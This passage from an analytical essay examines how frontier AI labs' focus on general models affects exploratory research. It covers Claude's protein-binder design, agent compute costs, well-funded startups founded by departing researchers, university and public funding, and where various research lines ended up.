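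But Claude still relied on the specialised programs that biologists use for this work. It chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source programs to produce the designs, and selected the best candidates. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* names two of these programs, RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, both from a University of Washington laboratory. Claude Science can also use a set of NVIDIA tools to run Evo 2, which analyses genomes, and Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict molecular structures.

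A general model can therefore widen what a lab does while depending on methods that other people developed. Jonah Cool, who works on Anthropic's life-science partnerships, told Fortune (2026) that the company's approach differed from AlphaFold because it was embedding AI into scientific teams' "daily work". That may help more biologists than another AlphaFold would. But somebody still has to invent the next RFdiffusion, and a lab that can use it for free has little reason to pay for its development. This is Arrow's problem in reverse, because here a company benefits from the spillover of academic research.

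### Do agents make exploration cheaper?

Agents could help exploratory research survive by making each experiment cheaper. For the protein designs, Anthropic let the models use up to 12,500 hours of time on Nvidia's H100 chips in one 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running continuously, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the full allowance would cost $37,500. A drug company might consider this a bargain, since specialists have needed weeks or months for each target.

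A lab that is short of chips may see it differently. Suppose an experiment once needed $10,000 of researchers' time and $2,000 of compute. Agents cut the researchers' time to $500 but raise the compute to $3,000, because agents run on chips too.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one experiment | $12,000 | $3,500 |
| Experiments for $1.2 million | 100 | 343 |
| Compute used for those experiments | $200,000 | $1.03 million |
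| Experiments if the lab can get only $200,000 of compute | 100 | 67 |

The lab can run more than three times as many experiments for the same money if it can get enough chips, but a third fewer if its supply of chips is fixed. Agents therefore make exploration easier where people's time is the main constraint, as in much of biology, and may make it harder at a lab where researchers already wait for chips.

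Choosing experiments better could change this result. With Claude's higher success rate, biologists would need to test roughly 1.5 to 3.5 times fewer proteins for each one that works. If agents learned to choose AI experiments equally well, a lab could learn as much from 67 experiments as it once did from 100. But the lab might use the freed chips to run more experiments on its main model rather than to test unusual ideas.

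### What the people who left are studying

Some researchers who wanted to work on other methods have raised large sums outside the labs. Four companies with well-known founders cover a range of approaches.

| Company | Founder and former employer | Research | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | An undisclosed approach to building safe superintelligence | More than $3 billion by July 2026 |
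| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI | Training and adapting language models | About $2 billion by January 2026 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | Models of how the physical world behaves | $1.03 billion in March 2026 |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, OpenAI | New learning algorithms and alternatives to the transformer | $100 million, with up to $500 million more sought in August 2026 |

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) contrasted its narrow purpose with OpenAI's turn to commerce. According to CTech, investors value the company at $32 billion, and it says it has spent two years on a new research direction instead of simply building larger models. In July 2026 it still had no chatbot or service for developers, as i-SCOOP notes. It has kept to its plan so far, even though Gross left for Meta. But it publishes so little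 about its research that outsiders can't tell how different the new direction is, and other researchers can't build on it.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has made the clearest break with language models. Its world models are meant to understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complicated actions, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun's approach trains a program to predict a simplified description of what will happen next, rather than every pixel of a video. He first hoped to raise €500 million (about $586 million). In March 2026, when the company was less than three months old, it raised about $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

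AMI has also promised to publish papers and release its code. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that "things move faster when they're open", according to Metavert. If the company keeps that promise, the field may gain more from LeCun's work at AMI than it would have from the same work inside a more secretive Meta. But AMI could become more secretive once it has a product to protect.

Tworek's Core Automation pursues the sort of research he couldn't get enough compute for at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, it is developing learning algorithms that go beyond the two main stages of training today's models, and model designs that it hopes will scale better than transformers. It also wants to automate its research, with small teams directing many agents. Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* reports that by May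 2026 the company's agents were reading papers, setting up experiments and fixing code, but it had nothing to sell.

Core Automation first sought between $500 million and $1 billion, according to AI CERTs' *AI Startup Funding*. Its first round raised only $100 million, at a $1 billion valuation, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*, and by May the company was discussing a new round at a valuation of about $4 billion. Axios (2026) found an August filing for up to $500 million and reported that the company had recruited people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Talented researchers will evidently leave a frontier lab for exploratory work if someone funds it.

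Thinking Machines adds the least variety. By January 2026 it had released papers on training language models efficiently and one product, Tinker, which helps developers adapt existing models. These subjects are useful, but every frontier lab already studies them.

### Few chips and large pay offers

A start-up without customers can use nearly all its chips for research, which gives it one advantage over OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) makes this point but adds that such companies may struggle to get enough chips. Chip makers give priority to the largest buyers, which are the established labs.

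The four companies had raised about $6.1 billion in total by the dates in the table, not much more than Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If AMI spreads its $1.03 billion over four years, it will have less than $260 million a year for all its expenses. That is under 1% of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026.

That may still be enough to find out whether an idea works. Researchers can test a new learning method on small models first, and LeCun's approach doesn't need to match a chatbot's knowledge to prove useful in robotics. The shortage will matter more if the method works at small scale and its inventors then have to show that it works at large scale. A frontier lab could adopt the idea at that point and overtake them.

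Safe Superintelligence has partly solved this problem. Its July agreement with Nvidia will raise its compute about tenfold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia also invested in AMI (SiliconANGLE, *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models*, 2026) and in Core Automation. It sells chips to almost everyone, so it can profit whichever method succeeds. By Nelson's reasoning, Nvidia therefore has more reason to support varied research than a company that sells only a chatbot, provided that the new methods also need plenty of chips.

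Start-ups also have trouble keeping people. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in late 2025, and in January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct, while OpenAI said it didn't share her concern and had been planning for weeks to hire the three. At least two more researchers left the same week, one of them for OpenAI.

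A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Large labs could offer more cash, and shares in OpenAI or Anthropic looked likely to pay off sooner than shares in a new company. Unclear product plans had also frustrated some employees. Zoph's new manager at OpenAI ran its applications business, not its research, so some of the people who returned may have wanted to build products. Neither Zoph nor Metz stayed at OpenAI for long, and their moves are better evidence about the market for language-model researchers than about what happened to exploratory work.

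Investors have funded start-ups working on methods that might replace language models and earn a great deal of money. They have much less reason to fund a study of whether chatbots make people lonely, or a review of a lab's safety plans. Start-ups can therefore continue only some of the research that labs drop.

### What universities and public funders can take up

Universities can do theoretical work, train small models and study other people's systems. They can also use frontier models without training them. A biology department could afford a $37,500 session like Anthropic's, but not the model behind it. Stanford's Biomni, an agent that can work across many areas of biology, relies on language models from outside the university. *A Research Agent for All Biology* explains that Biomni's designers can improve it by switching to a better model when one appears.

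This arrangement gives universities many new subjects to explore but makes them dependent on a few companies. A company can raise its prices, or withdraw a model so that nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. It may also study the same subjects as its customers. The Copenhagen dispute could make biologists reluctant to show unpublished results to Claude, even if Anthropic's biology team never saw them.

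Nonprofit institutes have begun to work directly with the labs. The Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large supporters of American biology, announced partnerships with Anthropic in February 2026. Researchers at the Allen Institute were already using Claude Code. The partnerships give scientists useful tools and direct contact with the company that makes them, but also tie more of biology to one kind of model.

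Public money would broaden research more if it funded things that companies use but have little reason to build, such as the specialised programs that Claude ran to design proteins, or reliable databases. Anthropic warns that an agent can ruin an analysis by taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, or by treating an incomplete genome as complete. It calls for biological data that agents can navigate more safely. Better databases would benefit every user, so by Arrow's reasoning they are a good fit for government and foundation funding.

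Making AI-written proofs understandable is another neglected job that university mathematicians can take on. A lab gets most of the attention when it announces a theorem, so it has little reason to spend months explaining the proof. For mathematicians, the explanation may be worth more than confirmation that the theorem is true. Hardly anyone doubts the Riemann hypothesis, for example. To work on an explanation, mathematicians need only the text of the proof, not access to the model that wrote it.

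Governments can fund methods that the labs ignore, but on a much smaller scale. Britain committed £59 million to safety by design, which was generous for mathematical work, but Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure each day in the third quarter of 2026. Public funders therefore can't compete with the labs on large experiments, and would do better to support work that needs many people and little compute.

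### Work that can't leave the labs

Some research has to involve a frontier lab. Outsiders can't test how a new training method behaves in the largest models unless somebody lets them train one. They can't examine the inside of a closed model without its weights, or study dangerous behaviour during training if they see only the finished model. Openly released models help, but the best are months behind the leading closed models, and a problem may first appear in a more capable system.

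Research that needs user data, such as the conversations behind OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning, faces a different obstacle. A university could survey users or ask volunteers for their chat histories, but people in distress may be the least likely to respond. Public money for chips would not solve this, because a lab would have to share data in a way that protects its users' privacy, or let independent researchers work inside the company and publish what they find.

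That kind of access would also help with research that a lab has a financial reason to avoid. If a company controls both the records and the decision to publish, a former employee can't simply continue the work elsewhere.

### Where each line of research went

In the table, "transferred" means another organisation has taken up the work, and "absorbed" means a lab continues it as part of its work on general models.

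| Line of research | What happened | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics at OpenAI | Delayed, then absorbed | The main research team, using general models |
| OpenAI's robot hand, trained without a language model | Lost at OpenAI | Later robots mostly start from general models |
| Game-playing programs | Absorbed | Agents that use language models in virtual worlds |
| Protein structure | Transferred | Universities, Isomorphic Labs and start-ups |
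| Video models at OpenAI | Transferred | Bill Peebles's start-up, Google and xAI |
| Tworek's work on continual learning | Transferred | Core Automation |
| LeCun's world models | Transferred | AMI Labs |
| Control of superhuman AI | Mostly absorbed | Labs' tests and monitoring of current models, and perhaps Safe Superintelligence |
| OpenAI's policy research | Partly transferred, partly lost | Former staff work elsewhere without inside knowledge |
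| Effects of chatbots on users | Partly absorbed, largely undeveloped | Labs' product-safety teams, with limited work outside |

Meta closed its protein research team in 2023, but the work continued elsewhere. Former members of the team founded a company called EvolutionaryScale, where they kept training language models on proteins without Meta's money and computers.

Robotics is the hardest case to classify. Researchers still train robots in varied simulations, as OpenAI did with its robot hand, so only the approach of building the whole system without a language model was lost. If general models keep getting better at controlling robots, that loss will matter little. If they reach a limit, someone will have to return to the older approach, which the best-funded labs will have done little to develop for years.

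The transfers could still fail. AMI and Core Automation have enough money to start, but neither has shown that its method can compete with language models, and investors may not wait as long as Alphabet waited for DeepMind. A frontier lab could also hire their researchers back before the work is finished, as OpenAI did with three members of Thinking Machines' founding team.
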